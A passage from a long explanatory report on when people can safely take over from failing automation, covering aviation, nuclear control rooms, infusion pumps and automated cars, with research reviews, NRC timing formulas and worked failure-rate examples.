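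Even so, flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which that gap affected an aircraft's path, and ATSB found the rate acceptable under the certification rules. The case for machine redundancy is very strong for stabilising an aircraft like the X-29, because no human can do it. A designer who relies on that redundancy cannot also count the pilot as the last defence for that function, and needs separate evidence that the backup will not fail for the same reason as the original. It also matters what happens when the backups run out, because an unstable aeroplane in flight has no minimal-risk state and, according to Stein, the pilot must eject or die.

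People may still be needed for the slower work around the function. After the second dive on flight 72, the computers switched to a mode without one of the two functions that had pushed the nose down. The crew then dealt with the remaining faults, diverted to a nearby airport and landed about 47 minutes later.

### Screening a function

Answering these questions can rule out a person as the fallback before anyone runs an experiment, even if that person is fully alert, well practised and already at the controls.

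| Question | A person cannot be the fallback if |
|---|---|
| How quickly does a small error double if nobody corrects it? | The delay before a correction takes hold is longer than about 1.4 doubling times. Test any function with a doubling time under half a second. |
| How soon after the first sign of trouble is harm unavoidable? | It is sooner than the fastest possible response by someone who already knows what to do. |
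| If the automation keeps running but goes wrong, can the person override it? | The automation can block or outweigh the person's commands until the harm is done. |
| If the automation stops, what manual control is left? | There is none, or it is too weak or slow to reach the safe condition. |
| Where does the person get the necessary information? | Only the automation receives it, or every source shares the same fault. |
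| Does the person have the necessary tools and access? | Only the automation can reach the equipment, or only it holds the keys or passwords. |

The answers can differ between two failures of the same function, so each failure needs its own row. On flight 72, they come out as follows:

| Failure | Is there time? | Do commands work? | Information and tools? | Could a person take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
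| Stall protection acts on false readings | No, the dive injured people within seconds | No, for 1.8 and then 2.8 seconds | No, the crew could not see the angle of attack | No |
| Stall protection switches off | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the stall warnings were false | Yes, the captain flew without it |
| Captain's airspeed display is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, two other displays were correct | Yes, he used those |
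| Automatic trim stops | Yes | Yes, using the trim wheels | Yes | Yes, he trimmed by hand |
| Automatic cabin pressure control stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the second officer controlled it |

If the stall protection stops working, a pilot can do its job by keeping the aeroplane away from a stall, but if it acts on false readings, the pilot cannot stop it in time. A designer who considered only the first failure would wrongly conclude that the crew could always take over.

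A "yes" in the last column shows only that a takeover is possible. The crew of flight 447, also flying an A330, had working controls and still crashed.

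## Functions that leave the human able to act but unprepared

A person can have working controls, clear displays and enough time, and still not know what to do. Operators learn much of what they know about a process by working on it, so the nurse who had been choosing the pump's rates all shift knew what to set by hand.

Automating a function may do more damage the more the person was learning by performing it. Researchers began testing this in the 1990s, mostly with students, and still disagree about whether the results hold for professionals.

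### Making a decision and watching one

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and varied how much of each decision was made by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Some participants worked without it. For the others, it recommended an option and left them to choose, chose an option and waited for their consent, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or acted entirely on its own. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

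Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and the problem was worst under full automation. They could still report the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people do less with information when they watch a decision being made than when they have to make it. Participants who kept some control over the decision lost less situation awareness.

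A slower decision makes a takeover unsafe only if it uses up the time available. A few extra seconds would hardly matter to a driver choosing a road but could have mattered a great deal to the crew of flight 447.

### Pooling eighteen experiments

The navigation result fits a broader claim, the routine-failure trade-off, which holds that more automation improves normal performance but worsens performance after a failure. It is also called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe testing the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

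Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions. If the more automated condition did better in C pairs and worse in D pairs, and the results tied in T pairs, then

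τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D)(C + D + T)]

Tau ranges from 1, if every increase in automation improved the result, to −1, if every increase made it worse. If an experiment compares five levels, and people recover fastest after manual work, slowest after full automation, and equally fast after the three levels in between, then the more automated level is worse in seven of the ten pairs and tied in three. Tau is then −7/√70, or about −0.84. Endsley and Kiris's experiment received this score for both return-to-manual performance and situation awareness.

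Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Automation helped | No clear effect | Automation hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported. The evidence for harm after a failure comes from half as many experiments, and barely more than half of those found it. The team used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of 0.031 for return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for situation awareness. Testing for an effect in either direction would double these to about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

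Tau also ignores the size of each change. Nurses in one hospital might fail in 5, 6, 7 and 8 per cent of takeovers at four increasing degrees of automation, while nurses in another fail in 5, 6, 30 and 31 per cent. If all the differences are significant, tau is −1 for both hospitals, although only the second has anything like a tipping point. The average of −0.337 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third, and it cannot show whether people gradually or suddenly lose the ability to take over.

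The return-to-manual figure covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. If participants followed wrong advice or missed a problem the automation had not flagged, the team counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness instead. The figure is therefore a poor guide to silent failures. It also describes people with little preparation, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and none let participants practise with failing automation during training.

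### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The team then looked for what strengthened the trade-off. Participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and the type of display made no clear difference, but the stage of automation did. In six of the experiments, the less automated versions only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated ones also selected an action. The average tau for return-to-manual performance in these six was −0.90. The team proposed a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, beyond which people become much more vulnerable to an automation failure.

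The generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, is a good reason to expect this. If a pump warns that a patient's blood pressure is falling, the nurse still has to consider the patient's condition and choose a rate, whereas a nurse given the rate by the pump can accept it without thinking about any of that.

But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four didn't measure return-to-manual performance. The two taus were −0.816 and −1. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments with return-to-manual data average about −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero on the one-tailed test used in the meta-analysis. So the case for the boundary, and much of the case for any loss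 of return-to-manual performance, depends on two experiments from one group. The meta-analysis team also found the boundary by searching the data for patterns, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The 18 experiments also do not show how to weigh stage against authority, because none of them compared a machine that had a lot of authority at an early stage with one that had little authority at a later stage. A hospital might choose between a pump that interprets the readings and shows the nurse only its conclusion, and a pump that shows everything and suggests a rate. The proposed boundary favours the first pump because it leaves the choice of rate to the nurse, but the nurse would have to base that choice on an analysis he or she could not check.

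The team concluded that every increase in automation probably makes performance after a failure somewhat worse, and that no medium level avoids this. They recommended that people stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever return-to-manual performance is a serious concern. This implies that performance declines gradually, with one steeper stretch, rather than staying safe across a range of levels and then dropping suddenly.

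### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), questioned whether any of this applies to complex professional work. They reviewed the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students. Only one, with air traffic controllers, had measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no significant effect. The controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft than by hand, but with 20 controllers the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

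Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the claim on licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Each crew worked by hand and with each of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

Every scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, so the procedure system could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. A new disturbance, and later an automatic reactor shutdown, triggered the relief system again. Each time, the crew had to block the stuck valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

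The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or their performance after the failure. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

Other simulator studies seemed to point the same way. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed a 2009 study in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with system failures. The researchers combined performance data, recordings, interviews and the judgement of an expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They identified 17 cases for closer study in which the crew was probably out of the loop, and 127 in which it appeared to be in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

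In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not measurably worsen performance after a failure. But the published statistics imply only a handful of participants, so the experiment could easily have missed real harm. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and could choose not to use the procedure system.

### Weighing the objections

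Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the study of licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept the original conclusion.

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, worked as designed. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there is little reason to expect a more capable assistant to make them slower. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that automation depends on the equipment around it, and that operators experience any loss of its help as a failure. However automation failure is defined, a takeover requires someone to resume work that the automation was doing. The crews did this when the stuck valve halted the procedure system, but for much of the scenario their main problem was finding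 and blocking a leak, which the system does not seem to have been doing for them. The objection therefore largely holds, and the experiment is better evidence about handling plant faults with automated help than about taking over when that help stops.

Eight crews is also a very small sample. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is slightly larger than its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the test might have been weak. In *The Harder They Fall* they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent.

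That reanalysis makes a large effect much less likely, but a smaller loss could still have gone undetected, because statistical power always refers to an effect of a particular size. A designer would learn more from the range of delays consistent with the data. For example, if that range included crews being up to 20 seconds slower with more automation, the delay would be harmless in a plant with ten minutes to spare but dangerous in one with 15 seconds.

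Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures because it did not measure routine performance. A loss of performance after a failure would still have been visible. The more important problem is that, without routine data, readers cannot check whether the automation changed the crews' work. If the most automated version made little difference to routine work, nobody should expect it to make much difference after a failure. The small 2002 experiment did include such a check, and the automation clearly helped.

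The disagreement over situation awareness is about how the researchers measured it. After each scenario, the operators rated how important certain process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has a properly validated measure for process control, that stopping a simulation to question the crew disturbs their work, and that the meta-analysis itself had accepted indirect signs of situation awareness.

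These are fair reasons for choosing a questionnaire, and the complaint about double standards is justified. But by the end of a scenario, a crew may have worked out things it did not know when the valve stuck. The reported rise in situation awareness is therefore very weak evidence about whether the operators were ready to take over at that point.

The last objection concerns the operators' own ratings. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. Both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the research question directly. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested the operators might have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it. The same crews performed no worse with more automation, so the ratings cannot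 show that takeovers failed. They could mean the crews were working harder to keep up, in which case a more demanding scenario might have exposed a loss in performance.

The simulator studies give good reason not to assume that the trade-off is equally strong everywhere. However, they do not show that professionals avoid it, because the best of them hardly tested what happens when the automation itself stops working. Wickens and colleagues call the trade-off's application to complex real-world work an open question.

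### What people lose at each stage

When a machine acquires the information, people are most likely to lose the ability to notice a problem, as the busier participants did in the engine-display experiment described earlier. This loss matters most when the machine fails silently, but after an alarm the person may still need to find out what the readings are. The meta-analysis has no separate result for this stage.

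The two Berlin experiments suggest that people recover less well when the machine selects the action as well as doing the analysis. Automating only the analysis therefore looks safer, but the experiments do not show that it is harmless, since people still have to resume the analysis when the software fails.

The evidence against automating the choice of action is the strongest, though still limited. It includes the same two experiments and the navigation study, where people recovered more slowly after the computer had been making their decisions. A convincing explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to connect the state of the process with what to do about it.

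Carrying out the action may matter just as much. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared levels of automation that divided four tasks differently between a person and a computer: monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and implementing the choice. Automating implementation improved normal performance the most, but people who no longer did it themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. By contrast, situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option.

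This partly agrees with the proposed boundary, since the harm came from a function after analysis. But here the harm came from giving up the action, whereas in the navigation study it came from giving up the decision. The tasks differed, and a task that depends on quick, repeated actions probably suffers more when people stop performing them. A nurse would lose little by letting a motor turn the pump's dial, because turning it takes no skill, but a pilot who leaves all the steering to the autopilot loses practice in something difficult.

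One function in the 1999 experiment harmed return-to-manual performance, but the experiment scored only 0.025 on that measure in the meta-analysis, which is close to no effect. The score was low because the meta-analysis ranked automation by degree, and the harm did not increase steadily with degree. A hospital that compared its pumps only by overall degree of automation could miss a harmful function in the same way.

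More recent work has not settled whether operators can resume a procedure when the automation stops. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure, but they were studying workload.

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to say which of two systems is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning used records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done to check how experts in a 1998 study had classified six nuclear scenarios. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They also cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had based written policies on a fixed order of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and other features on and off in combinations that do not fit such an order.

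## Calculating failure from the time needed and the time available

Designers who cannot rank two systems by degree of automation can still compare how long people need to take over from each. A takeover fails if the person needs more time than is available.

Both the time needed and the time available vary. In intensive care, some nurses are slower to take over than others, and some patients deteriorate faster. The failure rate depends on how often a slow takeover coincides with a short deadline, so comparing the two averages does not give it.

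### The general formula

The NRC makes this calculation in IDHEAS-ECA, a method it published in 2022 for estimating how often people fail at actions that keep a nuclear plant safe. The probability of running out of time is

P(fail) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F_N(t)] · f_A(t) dt

Here F_N(t) is the probability that the person has finished by time t, so 1 − F_N(t) is the probability that they have not. The density f_A(t) describes how likely the time available is to be close to t. The integral averages the chance of being too late over all possible deadlines. For example, half of all patients might allow a nurse six minutes and the other half twelve. If nurses overrun the six-minute limit in 10 per cent of takeovers and the twelve-minute limit in 1 per cent, the overall failure rate is 5.5 per cent.

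The time needed ends when the process is safe. For example, if operators must cool a reactor and lower its pressure, the NRC tells analysts to include the time the plant takes to reach the required temperature and pressure. This is usually much longer than the time operators take to start the cooldown.

People can also have plenty of time and still get it wrong. IDHEAS-ECA therefore estimates a second probability, P_c, that someone fails to notice, understand, decide, act or coordinate with another team even though there is enough time. If P_t is the probability of running out of time, the overall failure rate is

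1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

With P_c at 2 per cent and P_t at 0.8 per cent, about 2.8 per cent of takeovers fail.

### When both times are lognormal

The integral becomes a short formula if both times are lognormal, meaning that their natural logarithms are normally distributed. A lognormal time cannot be negative, and its distribution has a long tail of high values. Control-room crews' completion times follow much the same pattern, with most crews finishing at around the same time and a few taking far longer. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted four distributions to recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best, so the NRC recommends it for the time needed. The NRC has too little evidence to recommend a distribution for the time available, so it suggests starting with the lognormal and checking whether others change the answer.

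If the two times are also independent, then

P(fail) = Φ((μN − μA)/√(σN² + σA²))

where

- μN is the natural logarithm of the median time needed
- μA is the natural logarithm of the median time available
- σN and σA are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the two times, which measure their spread
- Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

When σN is 0.5, about two thirds of takeovers need between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median time. A takeover fails when the logarithm of the time needed is larger than the logarithm of the time available. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, here with a mean of μN − μA and a variance of σN² + σA². The formula uses Φ to calculate the chance that this difference is above zero.

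In one of the NRC's sample cases, the time needed has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, and the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. Dividing the logarithm of 24/20 by 1.645 gives a σN of 0.11, and doing the same with 35/30 gives a σA of 0.09. The formula then gives a failure probability of about one in 380. An analyst who treated the 30 minutes as exact would set σA to zero and get about one in 7,900. The NRC allows a single figure for the time available but warns that using one makes the calculated probability too low.

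### How steady slowing produces frequent failure

Suppose that exactly 10 seconds are available, so σA is zero, and that σN is 0.5. For a median time needed of 3 seconds, the formula gives Φ((ln 3 − ln 10)/0.5) = Φ(−2.41), or 0.8 per cent. Repeating this for slower takeovers gives:

| Median time needed | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.06% |
| 3 s | 0.8% |
| 4 s | 3% |
| 5 s | 8% |
| 6 s | 15% |
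| 7 s | 24% |
| 8 s | 33% |
| 10 s | 50% |

Each row up to 8 seconds adds one second to the median. Going from 2 to 3 seconds adds less than one failure per 100 takeovers, but going from 7 to 8 adds nine. The person slows down gradually, but failures rise faster as the whole distribution shifts, because at first only the few slowest takeovers miss the deadline, and later takeovers of more typical length miss it too.

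A designer can also run the formula backwards, from an acceptable failure rate to the slowest acceptable median. One per cent of a standard normal distribution lies below −2.33, so the median must be no more than

10 × e^(−2.33 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1 seconds

At that limit, the typical takeover finishes with almost seven seconds to spare. A designer who watched a few takeovers would probably conclude that people had far more time than they needed.

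Failures can rise gradually or abruptly, depending on how much the time needed varies between people and situations. The NRC's default σN for control-room actions is 0.28, which puts the 95th percentile at about 1.6 times the median. With that spread and 10 seconds available, failures would stay below 1 per cent until the median reached 5.2 seconds, then rise more steeply than in the table. If everyone took exactly the same time, failures would jump from none to all as that time passed 10 seconds. Pooling fast and slow people increases σN, so the average failure rate can rise gradually even if each person has a sharp limit.

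The default spread of 0.28 may be too small. In the 1982 simulator times from Beare and colleagues, the gaps between medians and 95th percentiles imply spreads of about 0.45 to 0.9, although those teams were timed only to their first correct action. The NRC itself cautions that 0.28 may be too optimistic for work outside the control room.

Low failure rates also depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's slow tail. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the 3-second row would give a failure rate of about 0.01 per cent, roughly one-sixtieth of the rate in that row. A trial with 20 people could not show which rate was right, because it would probably have no failures in either case.

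### Automated cars at levels 2 and 3

Researchers have measured more takeovers in driving than in any other field. Most of the studies use the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which differ from the scales described earlier. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. At level 3, conditional automation, the car also watches the road. The driver may do something else, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration.

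Level 2 relies on the driver to catch failures the car doesn't announce, while level 3 relies on the car to ask the driver to take over in time. Researchers use "time budget" to mean the time between that request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. If that limit is a collision, the time budget is the time available.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 conditions, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found times from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with an average of 2.96.

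The calculation also requires the spread between drivers, which the range of study averages does not provide. Fourteen of the studies reported both a mean and a median, and Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. In a lognormal distribution this ratio equals e^(σ²/2), which makes σN about 0.48. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists means and standard deviations for 28 conditions from three studies. Converting these figures with σ² = ln(1 + (SD/mean)²) gives spreads from 0.26 to 0.56. The 0.5 in the worked example is therefore realistic for drivers and slightly cautious.

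Comparisons within the same experiment show what lengthens or shortens the time:

| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s longer |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
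| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a second takeover matters for the rest of the data because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in more than one condition. Many of the recorded times therefore probably come from drivers who had already practised taking over, unlike a driver whose car fails for the first time in a year.

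Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, with other conditions held equal, the mean time was 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at level 3 or above. With 5 seconds available and a spread of 0.5, this half-second difference would raise the share of drivers who respond too late from about 0.6 to 2.7 per cent. But only 62 of the 520 conditions were at level 2. The level 3 experiments also tended to give drivers more time and more distracting tasks, and the statistical model may not have fully separated the effects of these differences from the effect of the level itself.

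The reason for a takeover can matter more than what the driver was doing. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had the same people take over in a simulator for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, while talking, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian than for the crash, while the secondary tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. More variability raises the failure rate even if the median stays the same. In the worked example, increasing σN from 0.5 to 0.7 at a median of 3 seconds raises failures from 0.8 to 4.3 per cent.

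### A first response is not regained control

The takeover times measured in these studies are shorter than the time a driver needs to take over safely. Liang and colleagues adopt a definition in which takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel. The car may still be heading for the obstacle then. Some researchers stop timing even earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. That interval changes little between scenarios, probably because the movement is close to a reflex.

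Drivers can need longer to stabilise the car after taking over than they need to take over. Liang and colleagues took the time budgets that ten studies had recommended and subtracted the average takeover times. The remainder averaged 6 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover time. The studies judged success in different ways, so 6 seconds is not a measurement of how long drivers take to stabilise a car. Li and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by comparing times after takeover of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that 4 was the shortest that kept the collision rate below the limit they had set.

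This makes a large difference to the race. Take the average of 2.72 seconds, which corresponds to a median of about 2.4, and a spread of 0.5:

| Time available | No input before the deadline | Less than 4 s left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 1.7% | 33% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The last column is illustrative, because it applies one experiment's 4 seconds to every driver and situation. But it shows why a 7-second budget can be too short even when it is well above measured reaction times. Gold and colleagues (2013) tested budgets of 5 and 7 seconds and recorded mean takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, yet reported that drivers with 7 seconds had poor situation awareness. Later recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

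Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes much longer, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They describe this pattern only qualitatively and give no figure for when results start to worsen. The formula should not be used to justify very long warnings, because in it extra time can only help. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, which would work only if the car could predict the slow cases as well as the average ones.

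### Failures that nobody announces

A takeover request shortened the average response by only about half a second, but that difference understates how much worse silent failures are than announced ones. Drivers who received no request usually faced a visible event, such as a stationary vehicle ahead, and only 34 of the 520 conditions had no request. Drivers who never responded had no takeover time to record, so the reported mean left them out.

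A silent failure adds the time taken to notice it, and some people may not notice at all. If a share q of people never notice in time, the failure rate becomes

q + (1 − q) · Φ((μN − μA)/√(σN² + σA²))

If 5 per cent of alarms go unnoticed (q = 5 per cent), 5.8 per cent of takeovers fail in the 10-second example with a median response time of 3 seconds. Training people to react faster could not reduce the failure rate below 5 per cent, but an alarm that everyone noticed would reduce it to 0.8 per cent.

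A single lognormal curve fitted only to the people who responded would miss this second group. The NRC's software lets analysts enter five points of the distribution instead, which the NRC suggests doing when people fall into two distinct groups.

The time needed and the time available should also be measured from the same starting point. The NRC counts the time available from when the operators acknowledge a cue, so any time that passes before the cue has already been subtracted. If an analyst compares driving takeover times measured from a takeover request with a deadline measured from the start of a silent fault, the comparison leaves out the time needed to notice the fault.

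### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. They warn that people may see little risk in a simulator and so feel less need to respond quickly. But participants usually expect something to happen, which makes them quicker. The net effect of these two biases is unclear.

The only large comparison comes from manufacturers' records. According to Liang and colleagues, Favarò and colleagues (2019) compiled 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the mostly simulated experiments. These times are weak evidence that ordinary drivers would respond as quickly, because the people in manufacturers' cars were probably trained to watch the automation and expected to intervene.

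Simulators show whether something delays a takeover more reliably than they show the exact times. If holding a phone delays a takeover in a simulator, it very likely does so on the road, but the delay could be longer or shorter than 1.33 seconds. Calculating whether there will be fewer than one failure in 100 requires the exact times, including those of the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot support a general rule about how much time is safe, since crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

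### What the rules for automated cars allow

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a driver who receives a takeover request has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. Ten seconds is well above the average response time in any of the reviews and is in the middle of the recommended range. According to the illustrative table above, very few drivers would fail to touch the controls within that time, but a few in 100 would touch them with less than 4 seconds left.

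If the driver has not taken over within the ten seconds this rule allows, the car tries to reach a minimal-risk state, so a crash does not necessarily follow. The time available before harm may be longer or shorter than ten seconds. For a visible obstacle, it depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect it. At 120 km/h a car covers about 330 metres in ten seconds, which is why Zhang and colleagues would rather engineers extend the range of sensors than refine the design of the takeover request.

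The newest UN rules put more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. A manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not create an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. A companion proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

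The rules cover cars that need no driver, but a person can still serve as the fallback. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asked regulators to define the "fallback user" clearly and consistently, and not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise these systems. A manufacturer that relies on fallback users should have to show what share of them would be too slow to take over, which a fixed number of seconds does not show.

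### People hurry when time is short

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the time needed and the time available are independent. Drivers who have more time generally take more time. In one experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average to take over, although few people should need that long to grasp a steering wheel and look at the road. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers with time to spare choose to respond more slowly than they could, and check the mirrors or adjust the seat first.

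A simple way to include this is to make the median time needed proportional to A^k, where A is the time available. If k is 0, people take the same time whatever the deadline. If k is 1, halving the time available halves the time they take. Gold and colleagues' two averages give a k of about 0.95. In an experiment by Huang and Pitts (2022), drivers took 1.75 seconds when they had 4 seconds available and 1.79 seconds when they had 7, which gives a k of 0.04. Three of the other experiments that Liang and colleagues list give values between about 0.25 and 0.35.

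Suppose a trial with 10 seconds available finds a median of 3 seconds and a spread of 0.5. The failure rates it predicts for other deadlines depend heavily on k:

| Time available | k = 0 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 28% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 5 s | 15% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 7 s | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20 s | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

If people hurry, assuming independence overstates the risk of running out of time at short deadlines. It also exaggerates the benefit of a longer warning. The last column probably understates that benefit at 20 seconds, because a driver who is taking their time can speed up as the obstacle gets closer, so the time someone took in a relaxed trial can be longer than the time they needed.

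Some of the apparent hurrying may not be real. A short deadline removes slow drivers from the average, because drivers who don't respond in time have no takeover time to report. If the median is 3 seconds and the spread 0.5 whatever the deadline, the mean among those who respond in time is 3.3 seconds with 10 seconds available and 2.8 with 5, even though nobody has hurried. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, this effect could account for only about 0.2 seconds of the 0.8-second difference, so most of that difference was probably real. An experimenter can avoid the problem by counting every missing response as a failure.

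The two times can also be linked across situations. If ρ is the correlation between their logarithms, the formula becomes

P(fail) = Φ((μN − μA)/√(σN² + σA² − 2ρσNσA))

If the time needed and the time available are independent, with medians of 3 and 10 seconds, a σN of 0.5 and a σA of 0.4, the failure rate is 3 per cent. A correlation of 0.6, as when people relax in situations that leave them more time, reduces it to 0.2 per cent. A correlation of −0.6, which could arise if the faults that develop fastest are also the most confusing, increases it to 7 per cent. A negative correlation can also arise when one action follows another. The NRC notes that crews who are slow with an early step have less time for later ones, and the same crews may well be slow again.

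Hurrying can also make responses less safe. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The NRC calculates P_t for people working at a normal pace and accounts for time pressure by raising P_c. An analyst who uses the short times from a hurried trial without raising P_c therefore counts the benefit of speed but not the added errors.

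Testing people at the deadline they will actually face, and judging whether they reached the safe condition, removes the need to guess how much they will hurry. But even with accurate times, the formula cannot represent one mistake leading to another, because it treats the time needed and the time available as fixed from the moment the takeover begins. A driver who swerves too hard, for example, may then have to correct a skid, which adds to the time needed while the time available is running out.

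## Modelling sudden loss of control

In some systems, the time a human needs to take over and the time available change as the situation develops. A machine may cancel a growing disturbance until it reaches its limit, or several systems may need the same operator's help at once. Unfinished work may slow down the person who has to finish it, and machines may react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Each of these mechanisms can produce a real tipping point and needs a different remedy.

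### Hidden compensation

Suppose a disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute. The machine can cancel up to 20 units, and a person could cancel up to 25 by hand. For 20 minutes the process looks normal. Then it starts to drift, and the person has 5 minutes to take over before the disturbance is too large to cancel by hand. With the blood-pressure pump, the disturbance would be the bleeding, and a nurse might be able to compensate for more of it than the pump can, because a nurse can also give blood.

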